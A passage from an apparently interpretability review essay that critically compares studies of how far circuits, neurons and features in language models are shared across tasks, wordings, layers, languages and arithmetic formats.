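Two other studies found components shared between tasks that are more obviously alike. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, had GPT-2 small continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. Four heads mattered for all three, and removing any one of them lowered performance by 28% to 79%. Removing one late MLP block, which they think computes the next item, lowered it by more than 90%. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a small transformer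 on ten ways of editing strings. The circuits for several operations that include copying, such as repeating a string, could also do plain copying, and combined circuits could perform operations beyond those of the original circuits.

The same components might also appear in unrelated tasks. Merullo and colleagues checked two such tasks, choosing a plausible end year for a war and naming a country's capital. Only 4 of the 18 components in the end-year circuit were also in the coloured-objects circuit, as were 4 of the 16 in the capitals circuit. But each of these circuits included nine MLP blocks, and the main comparison had covered only heads. Counting only heads, the overlap is 4 of 9 and 4 of 7, whereas 25 of the 28 heads in the coloured-objects circuit are also in the IOI circuit. Heads that match repeated words or copy them do seem to be general, but the two main tasks share more than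 those heads.

### Reuse and specificity

Li and Subramani tested whether a task's components are specific to that task. They used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions from the ARC benchmark. They tested five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

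For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every component and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these. Their reuse score measures how much of a typical example's circuit the task's circuit covers:

reuse = average over examples of (components in both the example's circuit and the task's circuit ÷ components in the example's circuit)

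High reuse means that the model relies on much the same components from one example to the next. It does not show that they are particular to the task, so Li and Subramani also removed each circuit and measured the harm to every task:

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

Suppose accuracy on addition falls by 60 percentage points when the addition circuit is removed, and by an average of 58 points when one of the other five circuits is removed instead. The difference is only 2 points, so the addition circuit is barely specific to addition.

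The researchers repeated everything with individual MLP neurons in place of whole components. They also scored the parts in two ways, with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the same difference in activations by a modified gradient. RelP computes this gradient with attention patterns held fixed, so a part's score leaves out its effect on where a head attends.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
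|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits were therefore consistent within a task but barely specific to it, while neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent. The contrast remained when the researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

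Reuse can be high even when the model cannot do the task. Li and Subramani followed a 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, through its training on about 4 trillion tokens. Reuse of components was highest in the first 32 billion tokens and then fell. For most of the main training run, the model's accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks was close to chance, so the components it reused so consistently at the start can hardly have been a mechanism for solving those tasks.

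### How much of the model a circuit removes

The small gaps for components are weaker evidence against the older reading than they first appear, because these circuits contain so many MLP blocks. Based on the sizes and proportions that Li and Subramani report, the EAP-IG circuit for addition in Llama 3.2 3B includes all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, and the circuits for the other five tasks include between 16 and 21. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit includes about 24 of 26. A model that has lost most of its MLP blocks is unlikely to do anything well, so removing any of these circuits should harm every task about equally, even if each task also has a mechanism of its own.

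The RelP results fit this explanation. The gap averages 5.4 points, but it is about 13 points in the two Gemma models and close to zero in the other three. The component circuits that showed some specificity also left most of the MLP blocks in place. In Gemma 2 2B, the RelP circuits include only 4 to 11 of the 26 MLP blocks, whereas in Llama 3.2 3B they include 11 to 25 of the 28.

Li and Subramani also compared the harm from removing a circuit with the harm from removing a random set that had the same number of components of each type. This control has a similar weakness, because the random set has to come from outside the circuit. For addition in Llama 3.2 3B, the circuit contains every MLP block, so no matching set exists.

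Another of their experiments is more persuasive because it removes only part of a circuit at a time. They kept only components that appeared in every example's circuit. They then took the circuits of two tasks and separately removed the components found in both, only in the first and only in the second. Removing the shared components did the most harm to every task except addition. Removing the components found only in one task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. A component can therefore be exclusive to one circuit without being specific to its task, perhaps because the scoring method included it by accident.

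Addition was the exception. Removing the components found only in its circuit reduced its accuracy by 95%, while the other tasks lost an average of 25%. In all five models, addition's circuit also had the most MLP blocks, so the removed set may include blocks that other tasks use less consistently. Even so, component circuits can separate at least one task from the rest.

### Seventeen components common to six tasks

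In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. If the same number of MLP blocks and heads were picked at random for each circuit, about three MLP blocks and almost certainly no heads would appear in all six, so the number of MLP blocks in each circuit doesn't fully explain the overlap. The circuit with the fewest MLP blocks has 16, so 14 is close to the maximum.

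Li and Subramani did not examine what the MLP blocks do, but suggest that they may do general work such as turning tokens into a useful representation or storing knowledge. They did examine the three heads, and found that one sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern in heads that contribute little. Another divides its attention between that marker and the prompt, and in multiple-choice questions it attends to the answer labels more than most heads do.

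The third, head 15.18, sends 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt. It sends 34% to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the words "true" and "false" in logical expressions, and 47% to the names in IOI. This head seems to pick out the items that matter in each prompt. However, the evidence comes from attention patterns on 16 prompts per task, without a test of what happens when those patterns change.

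A head like this supports a more favourable view of general components, which Li and Subramani also consider. A model that could use each part on only one kind of prompt would have to learn every task from scratch. Parts that find and combine information in any prompt may allow it to generalize. If so, the sharing is real and important, but not specific to a topic. Two prompts about state capitals would share head 15.18 with each other and also with an addition problem.

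A component can also do different work in two circuits. Head 15.18 may perform the same operation on digits and names, but it passes on different information. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium are active in both of Merullo and colleagues' tasks but help in only one. Even within IOI, Franco and colleagues found that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small copies the right name in both name orders but receives different signals in each.

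Editing a shared component may therefore disturb unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani note that this concern applies less directly to methods that alter a single direction in the model's activations.

### Neurons and features

An MLP block in these models contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without using the same neurons. Component circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 under EAP-IG, while neuron circuits had an overlap of at most 0.19 for every pair except the two ARC tasks, which had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.56.

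That exception is some of the better evidence that related prompts share components that unrelated prompts do not. The colour questions are also multiple-choice, but their neuron circuits overlapped little with those for the ARC questions, so the answer format cannot explain most of the sharing. The remaining explanations are the science content and the style of the ARC questions, which come from the same benchmark.

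The drawback of dividing the model more finely, into neurons, is that few of them recur from one example of a task to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, each example's circuit has about 24,000 neurons, but the average task circuit has only 2,242. The specificity gaps show that the recurring neurons matter a great deal for most tasks, but they leave most of each example's circuit unexplained.

Li and Subramani found that features behaved much like neurons in Gemma 2 2B. Features might have been a better compromise, since researchers train feature dictionaries to give each direction a clearer meaning. The features came from sparse autoencoders that Google had trained on the residual stream. Average reuse was 17.3% for features, 9.4% for neurons in the same model and more than 90% for components. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. The specificity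 gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Feature circuits were about a tenth of the size of neuron circuits, with 226 features on average.

The IOI results show that features can recur across examples without being needed for the correct answer. In Gemma 2 2B, 256 features appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples, and removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by at least 12, which reduces its probability by a factor of more than 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

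The two removals are not equally severe, because each example's own set has more than 1,000 features. Even without the second removal, the first shows that the features common to most IOI prompts were not necessary for choosing the name. A researcher who studied only those features would have missed the part that determined the answer. This agrees with the view that different features can lead to the same kind of output, although these experiments do not show whether the later output features were shared.

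### Two methods applied to one task

Changing the scoring method altered the component circuit more than changing the task did. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while those that a single method found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 for EAP-IG and about 0.38 for RelP.

In an extreme case, IOI in Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit consists of 95% MLP blocks and 5% heads, while the RelP circuit consists of 19% MLP blocks and 81% heads. A researcher would probably attribute IOI mainly to MLP blocks or mainly to heads depending on which method they used.

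The comparison also weakens evidence from a single method, because if EAP-IG tends to rank MLP blocks highly whatever the prompt, that alone will make circuits for different tasks look alike. The overlap also varies widely between models around the average of 0.56. The reported circuit sizes imply an average of about 0.8 in the two Gemma models, where nearly all the components are MLP blocks, and about 0.4 in the other three. In Llama 3.2 3B, random sets with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks would overlap by about 0.16, while the actual overlap is about 0.35. The tasks share more components than the mix predicts, but the excess is much smaller than the overall average suggests.

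The main contrast between components and neurons appeared with both methods, so it is more certain than the identity of the shared components. Li and Subramani found their 17 common components with EAP-IG, and a similar search with RelP could give a different list.

### Connections between components

Two tasks can use the same MLP block but connect it to different parts of the model, so edges offer another way to examine a shared component. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared edge circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement. The other five required facts or reasoning, such as naming a capital or tracking which object is in which box. For each task, the researchers used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit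 that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance.

Every circuit contained all of the model's MLP blocks, which supports the view that these blocks are general-purpose. Most of the edges common to all ten tasks connected one MLP block to another. But the circuits as a whole had a median overlap of only 0.11, which is about ten times what chance would predict for circuits of this size and far below Li and Subramani's figure for components.

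Removing the common edges from every circuit cut the circuits to half their size or less, yet the median overlap fell only to 0.10, so pairs of tasks must also share edges that not every task uses. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital. IOI, coloured objects and box tracking had an average overlap of 0.27, and removing the common edges did not change the ranking of pairs. Merullo and colleagues' pair of tasks therefore still stands out in larger models, with a different method and with the common edges removed.

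Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks, using a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance on corrupted prompts. The median score was 0.11 between language-form tasks and 0.14 between tasks in the other group. Between the groups, the median was 0.05 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. These transfer tests separated the two groups better than overlap did, though a circuit usually did poorly even on other tasks in its own group.

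These low scores are compatible with the harm that Li and Subramani found when they removed another task's circuit, because shared components can be necessary for every task without being sufficient for any of them. Their experiment tested whether the model needs those components to do a task, while the transfer tests measured whether the components are enough to do it.

### Language and arithmetic

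In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) later chose tasks more carefully to separate the wording of a prompt from the work it requires. They gave the models the same arithmetic expressions with different instructions. One prompt asks for the answer to 2 * 12 + 3, and another asks for the expression in words. They also included calculations written in words, word problems, three tasks on grammar and word meaning, and two tasks on finding the innermost part of an expression or a sentence.

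They used 500 pairs of prompts for each of the ten tasks and kept the top 2.5% of edges in each circuit. The five models were three sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. In the two largest, overlap was low for most pairs of tasks but noticeably higher between calculation in digits and in words, and also higher between writing an expression in words and converting it back. The circuits for calculating an expression and for writing it in words were not especially similar, even though the prompts contained the same expressions. The circuits therefore depended more on what the model had to do than on the symbols it read.

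The transfer scores for Qwen3 8B, on the same scale as before, show the separation more clearly:

| Circuit from | Calculation | Spelling out | Verb agreement | Pronoun agreement | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in digits | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out an expression | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
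| Pronoun agreement | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Naming a category ("roses, and other flowers") | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The calculation circuit was almost useless for the three language tasks. The language circuits did better on calculation, scoring 0.23 to 0.29, nearly half of the calculation circuit's 0.60. General edges might explain this if calculation depends on them more than the language tasks do. But the effect was much weaker in Gemma 2 2B, where the language circuits scored 0.02 to 0.09 on calculation and the calculation circuit scored 0.41.

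The parsing tasks tested whether similar structure leads to a shared circuit. In "6 + 2 * 5", the multiplication forms a unit inside the larger expression, much as "many students" does in "many students study". In Qwen3 8B, the circuit for parsing sentences scored 0.18 on expressions, and the circuit for parsing expressions scored 0.14 on sentences, while each scored at least 0.57 on its own task. The model does not seem to use one parsing circuit for both.

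Oddly, the verb and pronoun circuits scored 0.31 and 0.35 on parsing expressions, higher than the circuit for parsing sentences. This is partly because the scoring covered only the first token of the answer, so the model only had to distinguish "2" from "6", not produce the whole term "2 * 5". When Kisako and colleagues scored the complete answer, the transfer from the language tasks fell.

When the comparison used the smallest circuits that recovered more than 85% of performance instead of circuits of a fixed size, the language and arithmetic tasks separated at least as clearly, and the spelling circuits did worse on other tasks. Some of the transfer at a fixed size had probably come from edges that spelling did not need. Kisako and colleagues also caution that a few edges may be important to several tasks. Overlap counts every edge equally, so two circuits with low overlap can still depend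 on the same important edges.

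## Whether the shared part lies near the input or near the output

An overlap score for a whole circuit does not show how deep in the model the shared parts lie. If prompts share output features but reach them by different routes, their overlap should be highest in the late layers. In the most detailed comparison by depth, overlap was instead highest in the early layers. However, that comparison used prompts with different answers, and the prediction is about prompts with the same answer.

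### Prompts about different entities

Besides swapping features between prompts, Birardi and Paulo tested how far the features in one attribution graph recur in others. The June 2026 revision of their paper covers 97 entities (US cities, book characters, products and paintings). For each entity, they generated five differently worded prompts with the same answer and built a graph for each prompt in Gemma 2 2B.

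The paper presents the resulting overlaps, which average between 0.29 and 0.47, as overlaps across phrasings. However, the number of pairs suggests that they compare questions about different entities, such as Dallas and Oakland, rather than different wordings of the same question. The paper reports 1,225 pairs for the city questions, which is the number of pairs that 50 cities form (50 × 49 ÷ 2). Five phrasings of each city's question would give 500 pairs. The counts for the other three kinds of question also match pairs of different entities.

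| Question | Pairs | All layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 1,225 | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.440 | 0.293 |
| Author of the book with a character | 210 | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.340 | 0.184 |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 91 | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.308 | 0.164 |
| First name of a painting's artist | 66 | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.212 |

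The overall figures were above chance for all four kinds of question (p < 0.001), and the overlap was always lowest in the late layers. Birardi and Paulo conclude that the early layers hold features common to all entities, while the late layers hold features specific to each. The overlap fell most steeply for products and least steeply for paintings, where it was slightly higher in the middle layers than in the early ones. Birardi and Paulo have no explanation for the paintings result.

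Much of the backbone may come from words the prompts share. In the basic state question only the city's name changes, so any features for "capital", "state" and "containing" will be active for every city. Early layers mostly process individual words, so their overlap would be high even if the model used a different method to answer each question.

Some late features also recur across entities. The graphs for Dallas and Oakland contain 265 distinct features in total, and 148 of these appear in both, an overlap of 0.56. This pair is unusually similar, at about the 93rd percentile for state questions. Of the shared features, 119 have the same label in both graphs and 29 have different labels. Fifteen of those 29 are labeled "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph.

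A single feature is unlikely to promote "Austin" in one prompt and "Sacramento" in the other, because it always writes in the same direction. The labels are based only on where a feature is active, so these 15 may be general features for saying a capital or a city. If so, prompts with different answers can share part of the output stage too.

Birardi and Paulo also measured how much of a graph's influence on the output comes from features that appear in both graphs with the same label. For state questions, the figure was 74.6% in layers 0 to 5 and 16.3% from layer 16 onwards. For books, it fell from 39.7% to 4.3%. The figures for the later layers leave out features like the 15 above, whose labels changed, so they understate how much the graphs share near the output.

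### The comparison that would test the claim

When a model answers "Austin" to one prompt and "Sacramento" to another, its computation must differ somewhere near the output. Low overlap in the late layers is therefore expected whether or not the view is right. The result does not show whether two prompts with the same answer, "Austin", share the features that produce it.

To locate the shared part, researchers would keep the answer the same, change the wording, and measure the overlap in each layer. They would also need a baseline from unrelated prompts for each layer, because the chance level may vary with depth. Suppose that same-answer prompts overlapped by 0.50 in an early layer and 0.30 in a late one, while unrelated prompts overlapped by 0.45 and 0.02. The early layer would have more total overlap, but most of the sharing that depends on the question would be in the late layer, where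 overlap exceeds the baseline by 0.28, compared with 0.05 in the early layer.

The overlap also depends on which prompts are compared. Two wordings of the Dallas question both mention Dallas, so they probably share features for Dallas and Texas as well as for "Austin". A question about Houston has the same answer but a different city, and a question about a music festival in Austin might share only the answer. If the shared part lies near the output, the overlap between the Dallas and festival questions should stay near chance until the late layers, then rise well above it. If the model has separate features for each reason to say "Austin", the overlap would stay low throughout.

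Birardi and Paulo have some of the necessary data. Their five graphs per entity are enough to calculate the overlap between wordings in each layer, but their tables do not include it, and their significance test does not give a chance level for each layer. The state questions also use only one city per state, so no two cities have the same answer.

The type of dictionary complicates any test of where the shared part lies. Birardi and Paulo used a cross-layer transcoder, so a feature listed in layer 3 may write directly to layer 25. Overlap in the early layers therefore means the prompts share features that read from the residual stream early, but some of those features may have their effect much later.

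### Paraphrases compared layer by layer

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) reports the closest published measurement of feature overlap between paraphrases. Karne had a language model reword 300 English sentences from a translation benchmark, then asked native speakers to check the paraphrases. They accepted 96% unchanged and corrected the rest. Karne then compared the sparse autoencoder features active at the last token of each version in all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B.

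The average overlap was 0.63, meaning that two sets of equal size shared 77% of their features. The overlap stayed roughly the same from the first layers to the last, so there was no sign that paraphrases converge only near the output.

Three details limit what this says about circuits:

- Karne compared the paraphrases with a ceiling of 1, the overlap of a sentence with itself, and not with unrelated English sentences. An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one overlapped by 0.13, but two unrelated English sentences would probably overlap more.
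- Most sentences end in a full stop, so the last token is probably the same in both versions. This could raise the overlap, especially in early layers.
- The sentences are statements, not questions, so they have no particular answer for output features to promote. The comparison also includes every active feature, whether or not it affects the next token.

Comparing whole activation vectors gives a different pattern. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the middle layers, and fell clearly only at the last layer. Chance cannot explain the rise, because randomly paired sentences had a similarity of 0 at every layer. The paper suggests that the early layers process the paraphrases' different words and sentence structures, which the model then combines into much the same meaning.

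This result is nearly the reverse of the early backbone in Birardi and Paulo's graphs, but the two are compatible. Their prompts shared most of their words but had different answers, while the paraphrases expressed a common meaning in different words. In both cases, similarity in the early layers matched similarity in wording. However, vector similarity does not identify which features are shared, and a few strong directions can dominate it.

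Paraphrases can also diverge near the output. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which generates paraphrases to test whether a model's factual answers are robust, includes a question with the answer "Greek" and two rewordings that led the model to answer "film" and "English". The paper tracked the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one across layers. This preference differed little between the original and reworded questions in the early and middle layers, then diverged in the later ones.

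The paper concludes that such errors come from a late shift in preference, not from a complete failure to process the words. However, it shows only a few cases, and the model may hardly favour any answer yet in the early layers. A small difference in preference there could occur alongside large differences in the features that later determine the answer.

Prompts can also share very late components even when their output tokens differ. Feldhus and colleagues compared circuits for rating a text from 1 to 5 with circuits for giving a yes-or-no verdict on it. They locate the shared judgement in the middle to late layers and the format-specific processing in the last ones. In one comparison in Gemma 3 12B, only 3 of the 17 heads they analysed belonged to both circuits, but those three were in the last three of the model's 48 layers. No single depth therefore separates the shared parts from the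 separate ones.

### Graphs that end at a concept

An ordinary attribution graph explains why the model favours a particular next token. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, built graphs that end at a concept instead. They used a linear probe, a simple detector that scores how far the residual stream points in a chosen direction:

direction = average stream on positive examples − average stream on negative examples

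probe score = direction · stream

The positive examples might be toxic sentences and the negative ones harmless rewrites. The graph then traces the features that raised or lowered the score. This separates what a model detects from what it outputs. A model might detect that a quotation is toxic and still predict a harmless next word, and an ordinary graph would explain only that word.

All graphs for a given concept also have the same endpoint, whichever word comes next. They therefore resemble the missing comparison, but share an internal concept instead of an answer. Palit and colleagues studied toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness, and reasoning, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. For reasoning, the probe separates questions that need several steps from simple recall. They traced each concept mainly from the layer where its score rose most steeply, which ranged from layer 14 for truthfulness to layer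 22 for toxicity.

To check whether the concept and the next token depend on different features, they built both kinds of graph for each prompt. They then removed the features found only in the concept graph, or only in the token graph:

| Concept | Original score | Score without concept-only features | Score without token-only features | Next token changed without concept-only features | Next token changed without token-only features |
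|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 101.8 | 0% | 100% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 28.7 | 0% | 100% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | −20.9 | 0% | 92% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 41.8 | 25% | 100% |

The separation was clear for toxicity and sentiment but weaker for truthfulness, where removing the features common to both graphs cut the score to 2.9 and changed the next token in 67% of cases. The reasoning score was negative on every test prompt, so for reasoning a move towards zero means a weaker signal.

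Part of this separation may come from the method. Removing any features in the token graph that lie in later layers than the probe cannot change the probe's score, whatever those features do. The token-only sets were also 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the concept-only sets. Removing random sets of the same sizes would show how easily the next token changes.

Removing well over a hundred features related to a concept left the next token unchanged for three of the four concepts. Two prompts could therefore share many features that represent their subject and still have different output features. To locate the shared part, researchers need to separate features that only represent the subject from those that help choose the answer.

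### Features that recur across a hundred prompts

Palit and colleagues next looked for features that predicted the probe's score across prompts. In the graphs for 100 prompts, the best predictors appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. They interpret this as a stable core with a varying periphery, and many of the core features were in early layers.

The depth varied by concept. For toxicity, two features in layer 0 accounted for most of the signal, and each appeared in about half the prompts. One responds to insults about intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs. The best predictors of truthfulness were mostly in the middle layers. Three of them, all in layer 9, each appeared in only 14 to 21 of the 100 prompts. For reasoning, a layer 11 feature that responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual" appeared in 71 prompts, but in none that needed only simple recall.

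For sentiment, the most informative feature appeared in 87 prompts, but it was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it probably marks the type of text rather than the opinion in it. Palit and colleagues describe the same layer-0 feature as responding to expletives in the toxicity graphs, so at least one description is incomplete. A feature can recur because the prompts come from the same dataset, even if it has little to do with the concept.

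Their method of selecting features also inflates how often the selected features recur. They started with the 100 most active features and fitted a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks uncertain effects towards zero. A feature that appears in only two of 100 prompts can explain very little of the variation among them, and the shrinkage reduces its estimated effect further. With the penalty they used, and without rescaling the features first, a regression on a single feature would keep 71% of the estimated effect if the feature appeared in 50 prompts, but only 16% if it appeared in two. The best predictors will therefore tend to be common features, while most features in a random draw may be rare.

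The method also misses the most widely shared features, because a feature present in all 100 prompts cannot predict any difference between them. A fairer comparison would use features with similar activation levels, or repeat the selection after shuffling the probe scores among the prompts. The ratio of 6 to 21 is evidence that some features recur, but it does not measure the size of a shared core.

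### Overlap between graphs at neighbouring layers

Palit and colleagues also compared graphs ending at neighbouring layers for the same prompt. The overlap was low in the early layers, reached about 0.9 between layers 8 and 12, and stayed near that value. They take this as evidence that the model assembles the core early and keeps it.

A similar curve could arise without any special core. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the two graphs can draw on nearly the same features. If every layer contributed equally many features and the graph simply grew by one layer at a time, a graph covering *n* layers would overlap with the previous one by:

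overlap = (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

This gives 0.5 for two layers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten, close to the reported pattern. The overlap is not completely automatic, because each layer has its own probe, and probes with very different directions would produce different graphs. But it provides little evidence about whether different prompts share features, especially because Palit and colleagues show only one prompt per concept.

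The comparison between different concepts is more useful. Graphs for truthfulness and reasoning overlapped by less than 0.07 at every combination of layers. Overlap was highest when both graphs ended in early layers or both in late ones, but they always shared fewer than about 40 features, compared with hundreds that belonged to only one concept. Even concepts that seem closely related therefore had little in common at this level of detail.

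### Following one fact through an edit

Another way to find the features for a fact is to change the fact in the model and see which features change. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, did this in Gemma 2 2B with MEMIT, a method that edits stored facts by slightly changing the weights of several MLP blocks. For example, they changed the Eiffel Tower's stored location from Paris to Rome and compared attribution graphs for the same prompt before and after the edit.

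Their software can also score how consistently a feature recurs when the fact stays the same and the wording changes. It adds up a feature's scores over all token positions in each phrasing and divides by the phrasing's median. It discards features that strengthen in some phrasings and weaken in others, then combines the rest:

combined score = (average over phrasings of score^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ determines whether the result favours consistency or a single strong response. If one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings and another scores 4 on one and 0 on the rest, both average 1. The first feature's combined score is 1 with either ρ = ½, which Friedman and Song call "breadth", or ρ = 2, which they call "peak", while the second's rises from 0.25 to 2.

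This is close to what is needed to test whether paraphrases share features. Sorting the breadth scores by layer would show where the recurring features lie. Friedman and Song released the tool without evaluating it, so there are no such results yet. The score covers only features that change with the edit, so it would miss general features that every phrasing uses in the same way.

The single-prompt results show where the edited fact appears. Features for the old answer were concentrated at the last token in layers 15 to 25. Features for the new answer appeared at the end of the subject's name in layers 7 to 10, and again at the last token in late layers. The features in layers 7 to 10 are at least partly a result of the editing method, which changes layers 3 to 10.

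After an edit, the transcoder accounted for much less of the model's computation on the edited prompt and on paraphrases of it, but its performance barely changed on prompts about other subjects. The model must therefore use some of the same altered computation for the paraphrases. This is weak evidence that the prompts share a route before the output, because a paraphrase normally keeps the subject's name, and the edit takes effect at that name.

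Friedman and Song also counted which features ranked highly across 25 different edits. A feature in layer 18 that promotes French tokens appeared in four edits, all involving French facts, which suggests that some late features are tied to a topic rather than to one answer. But a feature in layer 7 appeared in 12 edits and one in layer 25 appeared in 11, and neither had a clear meaning or a common topic across its edits. The layer-7 feature was active at the subject's name, inside the range of layers that the edit changes, so it may have reflected the editing procedure.

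### Depth and what the prompts have in common

In these studies, where the circuits overlap depends mostly on what the researchers held fixed across prompts. Prompts with the same words overlap near the input, and prompts with the same meaning can be similar well before the output. None of the studies compares prompts that share only their answer, so they don't test the claim that the shared part lies mainly in the output features.

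| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Where the overlap lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birardi and Paulo | Kind of question | Entity and answer | Mostly early layers, least in late ones |
| Karne | Meaning and language | Wording | Roughly equal at every depth |
| *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* | Meaning | Wording and sentence structure | Middle layers until just before the last |
| *Hallucination-R1* | Meaning and correct answer | Wording and the model's answer | Similar preferences until the later layers, in a few cases |
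| Feldhus and colleagues | Text and quality judged | Answer format | Middle to late layers |
| Palit and colleagues | Concept at the end of the graph | Prompt | Early layers for toxicity, mostly middle layers for truthfulness |
| Friedman and Song | French subject matter | Edited fact | One recurring feature in layer 18 of 26 |

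## Whether circuits are shared across formats, languages and images

Most of the comparisons by depth used only English text, so the prompts often had many words in common. Changing the format, language or medium is a harder test of whether circuits are shared. An equation and a word problem have few tokens in common, and a sentence and a photograph have none, so any overlap between their circuits must come from later processing. It still matters whether the answer token stays the same, because processing has to end in a similar way for prompts with the same answer.

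### Arithmetic as symbols, code and word problems

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same arithmetic problems as equations, Python code and short word problems. All three versions of a problem contain the same two numbers. They also have the same answer token, because the models' tokenizers treat every whole number from 0 to 999 as one token.

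The researchers first trained linear probes on the residual stream to find where in the model the answer appears. In Llama 3 8B, the probes' accuracy at the last token of the prompt first passed 50% at layer 19 of 32 in all three formats. They therefore studied only MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards, and only at the last token. This leaves out the earlier layers, where the model reads each format.

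Each layer of Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons, and testing them all individually would be very slow, so the researchers ranked them in two stages:

1. Attribution patching estimated every neuron's effect on the answer, and the 2,000 highest-scoring neurons in each layer went on to the next stage.
2. Activation patching measured the effects of those 2,000 directly, and the researchers kept the top 200 in each layer.

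In the first stage, each neuron's score was its average effect plus one standard deviation. Adding the standard deviation favours neurons whose effect varies from problem to problem, although the paper describes the score as favouring consistent neurons. The score affects only which neurons reach the second stage.

Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons separately for each format and operation, using only problems the model answered correctly. They then calculated a three-way Jaccard overlap across the formats.

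### Why the overlap rises and then falls

For all four operations, the three-way overlap was highest when each list contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it fell as the lists grew. A shared core could produce such a peak if, for example, the same 50 neurons mattered most in every format, but in a different order in each, and the formats shared none of the lower-ranked neurons.

| Neurons in each list | In all three lists | In at least one list | Three-way overlap |
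|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 0.4 | About 24 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 100 | 50 | 200 | 0.25 |

Short lists overlap little because each contains a different part of the core, and overlap falls in long lists because they include neurons from outside the core. Chance cannot explain this fall, since random lists overlap more as they get longer.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that lower-ranked neurons are increasingly specific to one format. But those neurons also have smaller effects, so small measurement errors could change their order. The overlap between two lists for the same format, each made from half of the problems, might fall in a similar way. Comparing such lists would show how much of the drop comes from the format.

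The shared set is far too large to be due to chance. For addition in Llama 3 8B, it contains 784 neurons. If these come from the lists of 200 per layer, as the paper's description suggests, random lists would on average share fewer than one neuron in total across all 16 layers.

### What the shared neurons do

To test whether the shared neurons are enough to produce the answer, Naganna and colleagues set all non-shared neurons from layer 16 onwards to their average activations. For addition and subtraction, performance was close to normal when they started from lists of about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Performance on multiplication and division recovered more slowly. Removing only the shared neurons quickly damaged performance in all three formats, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

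In both tests, the researchers left every attention head and all the earlier layers intact, so the model could have processed the equation, the code and the story in quite different ways before the shared neurons acted on them. The tests support a shared last stage but not a shared circuit from input to output.

Naganna and colleagues also tried to repair wrong answers. They found problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, then copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures came from different activations in a shared circuit, not from different circuits.

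However, both runs had the same correct answer, and the copied neurons come from layers where the answer is already present or about to appear, so the patch may have inserted the finished answer. A better test would copy activations from a problem with different numbers. If the model then gave the other problem's answer, the neurons would be carrying a result instead of helping to calculate a new one. Naganna and colleagues included this condition in their design, but they discuss results only for matching problems and random neurons.

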